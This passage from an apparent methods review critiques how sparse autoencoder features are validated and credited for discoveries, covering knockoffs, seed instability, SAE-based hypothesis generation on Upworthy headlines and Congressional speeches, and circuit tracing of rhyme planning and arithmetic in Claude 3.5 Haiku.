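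Korznikov and colleagues left the trained models unchanged and restricted what the SAEs could learn. In one version, they fixed the features' directions at random values throughout training, and in another they fixed the encoder weights, which determine which inputs activate each feature. In a milder version, the directions could move a limited distance from their random starting points. For one common type of SAE, the mild version had an average label score of 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. The headline comparisons overstate how well the random versions did, because the directions in the mild version could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves a lot of room for learning. With fully fixed directions, the share of the activations' variation that the SAE reproduced fell from 0.85 to 0.58.

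Of the tests Korznikov and colleagues ran, the probing test is the closest to post hoc selection. For each concept, such as a reviewer's sentiment, they picked the single feature that best separated positive from negative examples and trained a classifier on it. With fixed random directions, the accuracy was 0.70, the same as for a fully trained SAE at that sparsity. They attribute this to the size of the dictionary, since some of its tens of thousands of features will match a concept by chance.

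### Fake features that reveal how many real ones are flukes

A team can find a middle ground between accepting 164 flukes and accepting almost nothing by limiting the false discovery rate, the expected share of flukes among the features it reports. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with Model-X knockoffs, a statistical method that uses fake features to estimate the number of flukes. The task was to tell positive from negative movie reviews in 4,096 sentences from SST-2, a standard dataset. The features came from an SAE for layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Of the SAE's 32,768 features, Enkhbayar kept the 512 with the highest average activation.

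1. **Build a fake copy of each feature.** The fakes, called knockoffs, have the same correlations with each other and with the other features as the originals do. The procedure builds them without looking at whether a review is positive or negative, so a fake adds no information about the reviews that the originals lack.
2. **Let the originals and the fakes compete.** One regression predicts the reviews' sentiment from all 1,024 columns, with a penalty that pushes weak weights towards zero.
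3. **Compare each feature with its fake.** If the regression gives feature $j$ the weight $\beta_j$ and its fake the weight $\tilde\beta_j$, the score is $W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$. A useful feature should have a large positive score. A useless feature is interchangeable with its fake, so its score is as likely to be negative as positive.
4. **Set the cutoff.** Because of that symmetry, the number of scores below $-t$ estimates how many useless features have scores above $t$. The cutoff is the smallest $t$ for which the estimated share of flukes is at most the target $q$:

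$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \le -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \ge t\}} \le q$$

With a target of 10%, the cutoff was 0.158, and 129 of the 512 features passed. The formula implies that at most 11 features scored below −0.158, because (1 + 11) / 129 is 0.093, and a twelfth would have raised the estimate to 0.101, above the target.

Enkhbayar describes this as a guarantee that at most 10% of the 129 features are false, which is slightly too strong. The method limits the average share of false features over many repetitions, so any one list may exceed 10%. Enkhbayar also calls the other 383 features noise. Their scores split about evenly, as noise would, with 203 positive and 180 zero or negative, but weak real features would look much the same. So would a useful feature that duplicates another, since the regression needs only one of them. The paper also treats the features with the most negative scores as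 actively misleading, though under the method's assumptions some large negative scores should occur by chance.

A more serious problem is that the guarantee requires the fakes to imitate the originals accurately. Enkhbayar drew them from a bell-shaped distribution, but SAE features are usually zero. The feature with the third-highest score was active only about 5% of the time, and a bell-shaped fake of it would almost never be exactly zero. The regression might then distinguish the original from the fake for reasons unrelated to sentiment, and the 10% target might not hold. The initial cut to 512 features didn't use the sentiment labels, so it created no flukes. But it dropped more than 98% of the dictionary, including the rare features that might have contained an unfamiliar finding.

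### Testing the whole dictionary together

Carlson (2025), in *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data*, tests every feature before labeling any. He designed the method for economists who have text from surveys or experiments. In his main example, an experiment gives some participants a piece of information and then asks everyone an open question. A public SAE turns each answer into about 10,000 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a particular feature was active anywhere in the answer. The method then tests whether receiving the information changed how often each feature appeared.

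The researcher chooses $k$, and the procedure keeps the probability of $k$ or more false findings across all 10,000 tests, called the k-familywise error rate, below a limit such as 5%. With $k = 1$, this is as strict as Bonferroni. In the example with 400 letters, a simple version with $k = 10$ would raise the threshold from 0.000003 to 0.00003, and about three of the 200 real features would pass instead of fewer than one. Carlson's procedure should do better because it estimates how the features vary together instead of assuming the worst case. He proves that it remains valid in large samples when there are far more features than texts, and says it has useful power with several hundred responses.

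A language model writes labels for the features only after they pass the tests, using examples from the researcher's own data. A second step scores the labels on held-out texts. Because labeling comes after testing, the researcher can't test only the features with attractive labels, but could still write about only those. The researcher has few choices left to make, and Carlson suggests preregistering them. When he applied the method to three published economics studies, it recovered existing findings, qualified others and produced some new ones.

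Carlson also argues that a researcher would struggle to get a desired result by trying one SAE after another, since different kinds of SAE tend to learn some of the same features. The strength of this argument depends on how much the SAEs' features overlap.

### Whether a second dictionary contains the same feature

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in the seed, which determines the random numbers that training starts from. For SAEs with about 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. The disagreement appeared in three language models and with several types of SAE, and it was worse for TopK SAEs than for an older type that uses a penalty to keep features sparse. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up a model's activations,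 but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features the model uses.

This weakens Carlson's argument, since a researcher who dislikes one dictionary's results can train another and get mostly different features. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on one graphics processor. But a pattern in the data may reappear after retraining even if the individual feature doesn't. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a feature similar to a given one appears in an independently trained SAE. The stable features were mostly responsible for reconstructing activations and preserving the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface details of the text.

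However, groups of unstable features often covered the same small region of activation space across seeds. For example, one SAE might divide letters that mention time into "deadlines" and "past dates", while another might divide them into "months" and "urgent requests". Teams using either SAE would find that letters that mention time get more replies, but only the first team would announce a deadline feature.

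Agreement between seeds also seems to be a sign of accuracy, at least in artificial data. In *Beyond SAEs*, Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026) generated activations from a known dictionary, trained several kinds of SAE on them and compared the learned directions with the true ones. Across methods and settings, agreement across seeds had a 0.90 correlation with recovery of the true directions. They also proposed a training method that finds the best feature values for each input by repeated optimisation, whereas an ordinary SAE estimates them in one step. On real vision and language models, the method's dictionaries were 17.6% more consistent across seeds than the average of six existing types.

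Agreement can still be misleading if all the SAEs share a bias. Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some far more common than others. All four types of SAE captured about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Training the same kind of SAE again would probably miss the same rare features, which are where a team might hope to find something new. TopK did best in that experiment but broke down in Choi and colleagues' simulations as the dictionaries grew, and nobody knows which artificial setting is closest to a real language model.

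Seeds also affect the probability of making a finding with the tool, which is one of the two probabilities used to calculate counterfactual credit. If the deadline feature appears in only some dictionaries, a single successful seed overstates the chance that an average team would find it with an SAE.

### A feature that tracks an answer without causing it

A correlation between a feature and a behaviour may not be enough to support a claim about the model, even if it survives correction for multiple comparisons. "Gemma uses this feature to name languages" implies that changing the feature would change how Gemma names languages. Researchers test such claims by ablation, which sets the feature to zero, or by steering, which adds the feature's direction to the activations. But they usually find the feature by ranking features on how their activations vary with the behaviour.

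Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, compare features' statistical rankings with the effects of ablating them. Gemma-2-9B assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A statistical ranking with a correction for multiple testing selected 39 features for this task. Ablating the top feature barely changed the probability, while ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing their results, so it only illustrates what they then prove.

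Ordinary prompts show how the model's output changes along the directions in which activations naturally vary, but an intervention can push activations in a direction that no prompt does. Suppose a model has two internal numbers that are equal on every prompt, and its output depends only on the second. The first number predicts the output perfectly, but changing it alone does nothing. More prompts of the same kind cannot reveal this. Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs alone generally do not determine the size or even the direction of an intervention's effect, unless a researcher can assume more about how the model responds.

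Researchers with access to a model's weights can compute its gradient, which measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in each activation. Guo and colleagues tested gradient predictions on one layer in each of four language models, using eleven simple tasks such as naming capitals and adding numbers. The gradient predicted the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. A linear probe, a straight-line fit of the model's output to one feature's activation across prompts, did so for 17–35%. The probe scored below 50% partly because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as wrong, and the probe read only the last token of the prompt, where many of the features were never active. When they steered with five times a feature's maximum observed activation, the gradient's predictions were off by more than half for most features.

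This affects any claim that a model plans or reasons in a particular way. For such a claim, a discovery score can help researchers choose which features to test, but it cannot replace the test. The council claim is unaffected, since nobody proposes to change the letters by ablating a feature.

### Features that are real but earn no credit

A feature could pass every check here and still represent something already known, because none of the checks involves searching the literature or giving the same data to a team without an SAE. Enkhbayar's 129 surviving features predict whether a movie review is positive, but the method does not identify what they represent, so nobody can yet say whether any of them is new. Some may only detect words like "terrible". Carlson's method recovered some findings that economists had already published, and these passed the same tests as the new ones.

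Strict error control may even weaken the case for crediting the SAE. It favours strong links, which are probably also the easiest to find by counting words or prompting a language model. The features with the best statistical support could therefore be the ones the SAE was least needed to find.

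## Headline clicks and party speeches: hypotheses from text data

A close real counterpart to the invented council study is *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, in which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a method called HypotheSAEs. The method takes texts paired with outcomes, such as headlines with their click rates, and proposes properties of the texts that predict the outcomes. They applied it to headline clicks and party differences in Congressional speeches, which other researchers had already studied in detail, and reported "novel discoveries" about both. They also tried to measure novelty by checking whether their findings added anything to lists that others had published.

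### From an embedding to a tested hypothesis

HypotheSAEs works on text embeddings. An embedding is a single list of numbers, 1,536 of them here, in which a language model summarises a whole text. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small SAE on the embeddings of the dataset itself. The headline version has 288 features and the one for speeches has 4,096.
2. Keep the 20 features that together best predict the outcome.
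3. Have GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write three labels for each of them, from ten strongly and ten weakly activating texts each time. The method keeps the label that best matches the feature on 200 texts.

The selection in the second step uses the Lasso, a regression with a penalty on the size of its weights:

$$\min_{\beta}\ \frac{1}{N}\lVert y - Z\beta\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert\beta\rVert_1$$

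Here $y$ holds the outcomes of the $N$ texts, $Z$ holds the value of every feature on every text, and $\beta$ holds the weights. The penalty $\lambda$ forces many weights to zero, and Movva and colleagues adjust it until exactly 20 nonzero weights remain. The headlines come from Upworthy, an American website that tested several headlines for the same story on its visitors. For each story, Movva and colleagues took the headlines with the highest and lowest click rates and used the regression to predict which was which from the difference in their feature values.

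The final test uses texts held out from the three steps. GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model, marks which of the 20 properties each text has, and a single regression predicts the outcome from all 20 marks. A hypothesis counts as significant if its p-value is below 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025, the Bonferroni threshold for 20 tests. Correcting for 20 tests is enough, even though the SAE had hundreds or thousands of features, because the selection among those features used other data.

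This test evaluates only the written labels, so Peng and colleagues can tolerate unreliable features when they argue for using SAEs to find unknown concepts.

Movva and colleagues also prove that a good label keeps most of its feature's predictive power. They measure that power by the separation, the average outcome of texts that have a property minus the average outcome of texts that lack it, ignoring the sign. The separations of the label and the feature can differ by at most

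$$\varepsilon = \frac{1-\min(\text{recall},\ \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\text{property absent}],\ \Pr[\text{feature inactive}])}$$

Recall is the share of feature-activating texts that have the property, and precision is the share of texts with the property that activate the feature. If both are 90%, and the property and the feature each occur in a tenth of the texts, $\varepsilon$ is 0.1 / 0.9, or about 0.11. The separations of the significant headline findings range from 0.09 to 0.26, so even a label this accurate could in principle lose most of a typical effect. The proof is a reason to consider the method reasonable, but the evidence that it works has to come from the held-out texts.

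### Forty-five significant hypotheses out of sixty

Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with three methods that don't use an SAE. BERTopic clusters the texts by their embeddings, and a language model labels the clusters that predict the outcome. NLParam trains a small network to predict the outcome, asks a language model to name the network's units, and revises the names over several rounds. HypoGeniC shows a language model examples with their outcomes, asks for hypotheses, and goes back to the examples those hypotheses got wrong. Each method proposed 20 hypotheses each for the headlines, the speeches, and a third dataset of restaurant reviews with star ratings.

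| Method | Headlines | Reviews | Speeches | Significant out of 60 | Cost and time on speeches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29, 18 minutes |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92, 15 hours |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19, 3 minutes |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02, 10 hours |

These comparisons serve as baselines for judging counterfactual credit because every method got the same question and the same data. The alternatives could also spend up to fifty times as much money and time as HypotheSAEs. On headlines, HypotheSAEs has a large lead over the best alternative, which produced five significant hypotheses.

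The lead probably somewhat overstates how much credit the SAE deserves. HypoGeniC used GPT-4o-mini to propose its hypotheses, because by default it uses one model for everything, while the other methods used GPT-4o. Movva and colleagues also justify using the SAE partly because a language model can consider only a small number of examples at once, but newer models can consider many more. Finally, counting significant hypotheses favors methods that produce many distinct findings. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC had fewer significant hypotheses but predicted the ratings slightly better. Movva and colleagues reply that its best predictors, such as disappointment with the whole dining experience, nearly restate the rating. The reply is fair, and it also means that predictive power alone is a poor guide to whether anyone has learned anything.

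An SAE can also miss findings. On headlines, a model that predicted the winner directly from the embeddings did clearly better than one that used all 288 SAE features. The embeddings therefore contain some information about what attracts clicks that is missing from the features HypotheSAEs searches. A larger SAE didn't help, perhaps because the dataset is too small to train one.

### Adding to a published list

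For headlines, the published list came from Rafael Batista and James Ross, who had used a language model to generate hypotheses from the same Upworthy data for marketing researchers. They ended up with five, and confirmed each one with human annotators. Movva and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini mark the held-out headlines for these five properties and for the 15 significant ones from HypotheSAEs, then put all 20 into one regression:

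$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{A wins}) = \alpha + \sum_{i=1}^{5}\beta_i\,\text{old}_i + \sum_{j=1}^{15}\gamma_j\,\text{new}_j$$

They measure how well such a regression predicts by its AUC (area under the curve). Given one pair in which headline A won and one in which it lost, the AUC is the probability that the model gives A a higher chance of winning in the pair A won. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. The five old properties alone reached 0.59, and all 20 together reached 0.70. Each of the 15 new weights $\gamma_j$ stayed significantly different from zero.

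Among headlines that GPT-4o-mini marked the same way on the old properties, the new properties still correlate with winning. So the 15 findings can't all be restatements of Batista and Ross's five, and a marketing team would predict clicks better with both lists than with the old one alone.

The rise from 0.59 to 0.70 is much weaker evidence about the SAE. A list of 15 real predictors will nearly always improve on a list of five, whatever method produced it. The three methods without an SAE also beat the published list on headlines, with AUCs of 0.62, 0.65 and 0.66 from their own 20 hypotheses. HypotheSAEs' own 20 still did best at 0.69, but the tool's fair margin is 0.03 over NLParam, not 0.11 over Batista and Ross. Comparing lists of equal length, or putting every method's hypotheses through the same novelty test, would be more informative.

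A finding can also stay significant without being new, because the marks contain errors. Suppose a published study says that the council answers letters that sound urgent, and an SAE team announces that it answers letters that press for a quick reply. These are the same property in different words. Half of the letters have it, and the council answers 60% of those and 40% of the rest. A language model marks every letter once for each wording, and each mark is independently right 80% of the time. Among the letters marked "yes" on the old wording, the council answers 59% of those marked "yes" on the new wording and 50% of those marked "no". With 4,400 letters, about the size of the held-out headline set, this gap easily passes the threshold of 0.0025. The team's finding survives the control even though it repeats the published one, because two imperfect marks of the same property predict better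 than one.

Five hypotheses from one study are also only a small part of what people already knew about headlines. Movva and colleagues compare their findings with several other analyses of the same data, but only in prose, not in a regression. One analysis had found that negative words raise clicks, and HypotheSAEs refined this to situations that evoke discomfort and mentions of offensive behaviour. Another had found that emotionally intense words raise clicks, and HypotheSAEs narrowed this to surprise and shock. A more precise version of a known result can be useful, since an editor could act on it more easily. But by their own account, some of the 15 findings that the regression treats as additions refine published results.

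The speech test uses a longer comparison list, 150 two- and three-word phrases typical of Republican speakers and 150 typical of Democrats, which Matthew Gentzkow, Jesse Shapiro and Matt Taddy had published. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant on held-out speeches from 2005 to 2007. Counts of the published phrases gave an AUC of 0.61, and adding the 33 hypotheses raised it to 0.74. When they controlled for the phrases, 28 of the 33 remained significant.

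Here the published list is long but crude. It includes "oil companies" as a Democratic phrase, and a reader has to know some politics to see why, whereas the corresponding hypothesis is that the speaker criticises oil companies. The test shows that sentences about meaning capture something that phrase counts miss, but not that the content would surprise a political scientist, who would have inferred the criticism from the phrase.

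### What a headline editor would have guessed

The table below lists some of the findings about headlines. The separation is signed, so a positive value means that headlines with the property tended to win. The last column shows whether a method without an SAE reported something similar.

| Property of the headline | Separation | Closest finding without an SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions photography, images or visual representations | +0.26 | None |
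| Evokes discomfort or embarrassment | +0.16 | None |
| Refers to being surprised, shocked or unprepared | +0.16 | An element of surprise (NLParam, +0.14) |
| Mentions or emphasises a video | +0.13 | Emotional reactions to short videos (BERTopic, +0.15) |
| Asks the reader a question | −0.12 | A rhetorical question (NLParam, −0.12, and HypoGeniC, −0.11) |
| Mentions environmental issues | −0.15 | None |
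| Mentions actions that help a community | −0.16 | An inspiring transformation (NLParam, −0.08) |

Even the property about images, which has the largest separation, has an AUC of only 0.51 on its own. That is barely better than guessing, presumably because few headlines have the property.

An Upworthy editor would probably have named surprise and video right away as features that affect clicks. Matias, Munger and colleagues (2021) report in *The Upworthy Research Archive* that staff looked for stories that were "awesome, meaningful, and visual", and that editors watched the click counts during each test. An editor could probably have guessed the environmental finding too. Both headlines in a pair advertise the same article, so the finding is that a story about the environment gets more clicks when its headline doesn't mention the environment, and the site was famous for headlines that held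 back the subject.

The finding about good deeds is more likely to have been a surprise. Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023) note in *Negativity drives online news consumption* that Upworthy branded itself as a positive news outlet and that its headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Editors who wanted clicks would probably have used fewer positive words if they had known that such words reduced clicks. This is weak evidence, since they may have accepted fewer clicks for the sake of the brand.

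The SAE analysis found that headlines phrased as questions get fewer clicks. The opposite result would also have seemed plausible, because an editor could have explained that a question makes people want the answer. Two of the three other methods also found fewer clicks for questions, so the SAE would deserve little credit for the finding even if it had surprised every editor.

All of these judgements are subject to hindsight bias because they were made with the results known. Movva and colleagues could easily have asked some editors to predict the results before seeing them. The editors would see the 15 properties, mixed with others that turned out not to matter, and guess the direction of each. The share they got right would be a better measure of novelty than any regression on the same data.

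### An archive that came out in stages

Upworthy's successor company gave its records to researchers, who published them as an archive of 32,487 experiments from January 2013 to April 2015. In each experiment, the website showed visitors one of several "packages", a headline with a picture, at random, and recorded how many clicked. With so many experiments, anyone who looked long enough would find patterns, so the archive's creators divided the experiments at random into three parts, balanced by week:

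| Part | Experiments | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | 4,873 | Finding hypotheses and writing the analysis code |
| Confirmatory | 22,743 | Testing hypotheses fixed in advance |
| Hold-out | 4,871 | A study of how researchers use such data |

The Upworthy Research Archive's creators gave out the exploratory part first. According to the archive's description, a team could get the confirmatory part only after peer reviewers had approved its analysis plan. The plan took the form of a registered report, in which a journal judges the question and method before the results exist and commits to publishing the results whatever they are. The creators released everything in August 2021.

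Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) used the archive this way in *Linguistic effects on news headline success*. They wrote down eleven predictions about word choice, based on earlier research and 5,048 pairs of exploratory headlines, then tested them on 24,333 new pairs. Seven held up. All four effects that had been significant at the 0.01 level in the exploratory data, including those of negative words and longer headlines, were significant again in the same direction. Three of the other seven predictions reached significance only in the larger sample, and four did not reach it in either sample. One of those four was the prediction that addressing the reader as "you" would help, as earlier studies of headlines and songs had suggested.

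The full model picked the better headline 54.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This isn't directly comparable with Movva and colleagues' results, because they kept only the best and worst headlines from each test, which are easier to tell apart. Gligorić and colleagues' model also did better when the gap in clicks was wider.

Robertson and colleagues followed the same procedure with predictions about emotion. Each negative word in a headline of average length raised the click rate by 2.3%, which would move the average rate from 1.39% to about 1.42%, and each positive word lowered it by about 1%. They had also predicted that words of anger, fear and sadness would raise clicks and words of joy would lower them. The predictions held for sadness and joy, but the result for anger was inconclusive and fear lowered clicks. To explain the result for fear, they suggest that people share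 frightening stories in public but choose differently when reading in private. This is plausible, but they thought of it after seeing the result, which readers can tell because the original prediction is on record.

The two teams' plans contain 17 directional predictions in total, of which 11 came true. The researchers had read the literature and seen a sample of the data, so outsiders would probably have done worse. These predictions are the closest the headline research comes to a record of what people expected in advance, and their accuracy suggests that a fair number of the results were not obvious.

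Fixing a plan in advance prevents a team from changing its analysis after seeing the data, but different teams can still choose different plans. Robertson and colleagues and Gligorić and colleagues both predicted that positive words would lower clicks, and they tested this with the same word list on the same confirmatory experiments. Robertson and colleagues measured the share of positive words in every headline and found a clear effect. Gligorić and colleagues compared pairs of headlines by whether a positive word was present and found no effect at their threshold (p = 0.07).

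### Errors that new data from the same source repeat

Held-out data guard against flukes and the exaggeration that comes from picking the strongest features, but not against a fault that runs through the whole dataset. In 2023, a scientist noticed that some Upworthy experiments had oddly unequal numbers of viewers per headline. Matias (2024) reports that he and his colleagues found a probable cause. Between June 2013 and January 2014, a web cache had probably shown everybody one version of a page for a while, then another, instead of choosing at random for each visitor. This may have affected 22% of the experiments.

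The archive's creators had balanced the parts by week, so every part included the faulty months. A false pattern caused by the cache could therefore have appeared in the exploratory data and passed the confirmatory test. But when the seven teams that had published causal findings repeated their analyses without those months, no finding changed materially. Movva and colleagues received the warning in time and removed about 28,000 rows.

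Two other limits apply to every study of the archive. The website randomised which headline a visitor saw, but editors decided what the headlines contained. If editors who wrote about embarrassing situations also tended to write longer headlines, an effect of length could be mistaken for an effect of embarrassment. Gligorić and colleagues reduced this problem by comparing only headlines shown with the same picture, while Movva and colleagues grouped headlines by experiment, so the pictures in a pair may have differed. The effects may also be specific to the period. Robertson and colleagues found that click rates fell steadily as the site aged, and suggest that the site's style worked best while it was new. Testing on held-out headlines from the same weeks therefore cannot show whether shock still attracts readers today.

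### Comparing the answers of language models

Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the same idea to text that language models write. Llama 3.3 70B processes answers from several other models, and a public SAE with 65,536 features records which features each answer activates. The method ranks features by how much more often they appear in one model's answers than in the rest. A language model relabels the top 200 and condenses them into at most ten hypotheses, and a language-model judge checks every answer against each hypothesis.

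The main example is Grok-4, a model from xAI. Compared with nine other leading models, it clarified ambiguities 20 percentage points more often and invited further conversation 46 points more often. One prompt, a riddle about eggs in a carton, ended by asking how many had left the basket. Grok-4 pointed out that the riddle had never mentioned a basket, then answered several possible versions of the question.

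In the baselines, a language model compared answers to the same prompt and listed differences, which it then summarised or clustered. On the judge's check, the differences found with the SAE were larger on average, and the baselines used two to eight times as many tokens. The SAE method used fewer tokens mainly because each answer has to pass through the SAE only once, however many comparisons follow. These figures exclude the compute used to train the SAE.

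The size of a verified difference is a reasonable measure, but it favours narrow properties. Jiang and colleagues observe that the SAE tended to find specific habits, such as asking a clarifying question, while language models named broad qualities, such as flawed reasoning. A judge can check a specific habit more easily, but a developer may still care more about the reasoning. Kempf and colleagues adapted the same SAE method and found no clear advantage over their own language-model baseline, perhaps partly because they used a different measure.

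Another of their experiments comes closer to estimating counterfactual credit directly. They hid ten odd texts among 990 ordinary ones, pairing Croatian with emojis, baseball rules with slang, and conservative economic opinions with an academic tone. The SAE method recovered the planted links. A language model given all 1,000 texts at once found them in some runs but not others, depending on the order of the texts. Repeating the search ten times in different orders estimates the probability that the language model finds the links, which can't be estimated from a single reported discovery. But the researchers knew what to look for, so the experiment tests rediscovery, and the SAE method's advantage may not carry over to links that nobody planted.

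### Hypotheses that experts found helpful

A hypothesis can be true, survive every control in this section, and still be useless to the person who asked. Xu, Liu and Ai (2026), in *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates*, give the example of national parks. Mentioning them predicts a speaker's party because public land is unevenly spread across states, not because the parties disagree about parks. In Movva and colleagues' results on speeches, the property that most strongly predicted a Republican speaker was the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which is used to get routine business through. Republicans controlled Congress in those years, so they managed its business.

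Xu and colleagues let researchers name such a background condition, called a covariate, and change the selection step of HypotheSAEs to account for it. Suppose the covariate is whether a speech discusses policy or procedure. The method takes each feature and the outcome and subtracts their averages within the speech's group, which leaves only differences within groups. It then gives more weight to speeches from the rarer group so that the larger one does not dominate.

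They tested this on collections of bill summaries with planted differences. In the hardest version, where the relevant topics were rare, ordinary Lasso selection matched the planted differences with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.23, the same as labels written from randomly chosen texts. The adjusted method scored 0.53, and a language model that read samples of the texts scored below 0.10. The ordinary SAE method can therefore score no better than chance when the interesting differences lie in a small part of the data, because it finds the large differences first.

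For the real data, Xu and colleagues asked experts to rate the helpfulness of hypotheses on a five-point scale. Two computational social scientists rated hypotheses about Congressional speeches, and two education researchers rated hypotheses about how well teachers correct mistakes in mathematics lessons. Each method proposed ten hypotheses per dataset, and the comparison excluded those that both methods had found. The adjusted method averaged 3.10 and the ordinary one 2.50. Only five hypotheses per method remained, two about speeches and three about lessons, so each average comes from ten ratings.

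The experts didn't rate novelty either. They saw each hypothesis together with how common it was in the two groups, and judged whether it helped them understand the difference. Nobody recorded what they would have predicted. One expert volunteered that the breakdown by policy and procedure often confirmed what was already expected.

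## Rhyme planning and mental arithmetic inside Claude

Peng and colleagues' other main example of successful discovery is *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), in which Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. They found features for a rhyming word that are active before Claude writes the line ending in that word. They also found that Claude adds two-digit numbers along parallel paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit. Peng and colleagues write that such paths are "difficult to forecast" and infer that the analysis required discovering unknown concepts, but they cite no forecasts. Earlier papers on look-ahead and arithmetic in neural networks give some idea of what the field would have learned without the features.

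### Tracing a word back to its causes

Lindsey and colleagues used a relative of the SAE called a cross-layer transcoder. Claude processes text through attention layers, which move information between tokens, and MLP layers, which process it at each token. An SAE reconstructs activations, whereas a transcoder predicts an MLP layer's output from its input. In the cross-layer version, which the interpretability company Goodfire describes in *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the features at each layer help predict the outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features. Peng and colleagues count such tools as SAEs.

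To study one prompt, the researchers replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, keep the attention patterns that Claude used on that prompt, and add correction terms for the transcoder's errors. They can then calculate how much each active feature raises or lowers later features and the score of the next word. They call the resulting diagram an attribution graph. They delete its weak connections, label the features and group similar ones by hand.

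The graph describes the substitute network, so it supplies only hypotheses about Claude. To test them, the researchers suppressed or activated groups of features in Claude itself and looked at what it wrote. They fixed the labels and groups before measuring these effects, which removes one opportunity for post hoc selection. But they chose which cases to publish, and the method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

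### A rhyme word that is active before its line

Claude was asked for a rhyming couplet beginning "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and its most likely continuation was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced the word "rabbit" back and found that important parts of the attribution graph lay on the line break, before the second line began. Features for words that rhyme with "it" activated features for candidate endings, including "rabbit" and "habit", and these later raised the probability of "rabbit". The researchers had expected improvisation, in which features for sound and meaning meet at the end of the line and together favour a word that fits both.

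A feature can be active early without affecting anything, so the researchers ran four kinds of intervention. In one, they suppressed the "rabbit" and "habit" features and added a "green" feature from another poem, at each token in turn. This changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. Another tested the word "like" in the middle of the line. The "rabbit" features promoted features that are active before comparisons such as "like a", and when the researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude chose a different word that suited the ending "habit". They also let Claude rewrite the whole line after an intervention, taking 500 samples each time, and Claude restructured the sentence to reach the new ending.

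Finally, the researchers activated "rabbit" or "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the planted word in 70% of them. For example, after a first line about a bot named Claude, the model wrote "Who loved to chat like a rabbit". Hardly any of these poems would have ended in "rabbit" by chance, so 70% is a large effect. The figure may be slightly too high, since one of the lines printed as a success ends in "a timid hare".

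These tests are good evidence that the features can determine how a line ends and what leads up to it, but weaker evidence about how often Claude plans this way without intervention. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, the transcoder may have lacked features for the planned words, or Claude may have improvised. The researchers claim only that planning occurs in particular examples, though they suspect it is more common.

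### Two paths to 95

In the attribution graph for 36 + 59, two chains of features meet at the answer. The labels below paraphrase the paper's.

| Stage | Rough size | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | Add something near 57 | Add something ending in 9 |
| Combining the two | Something near 36 plus something near 60 | Something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| Result | The sum is near 92 | The sum ends in 5 |

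Neither the approximate sum, near 92, nor the last digit, 5, is enough alone, but together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. To find out what each feature does, the researchers gave the model all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted where the feature was active. A feature for sums near 92 appears as a diagonal band in the plot, and a feature for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 appears as a regular grid of dots.

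Suppressing the features for the rough size of the inputs weakened the rest of the rough-size path but did not affect the last-digit path. Suppressing the feature for adding last digits 6 and 9 made Claude's answers vary over a range of about five numbers, as expected if the model still had the rough size of the sum but not its last digit.

The same feature was also active in text with no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's volume numbers count from 1959, so the publication year is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature for a 6 plus a 9 with one for a 9 plus a 9, Claude's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998, whose last digit matches 9 + 9 = 18. This is probably the best evidence for the feature's meaning, because nobody had chosen the citation in advance as a test of arithmetic and the replacement changed the answer to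 a specific wrong year. When the researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the one, which does not match the graph.

### What the researchers remember expecting

Accounts of the team's surprise vary in strength. The strongest is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the announcement published with the paper, which says the team "had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* says the team began by looking for evidence of improvisation and did not conjecture planning features until they saw them. The mildest is in the comments on the LessWrong copy of the announcement. A reader was shocked that the team had doubted planning, since language models as old as GPT-2 already wrote verse that seemed impossible without anticipating a rhyme. A reply on the team's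 behalf said they had held various hypotheses, and planning "wasn't obviously the best one until we saw the evidence".

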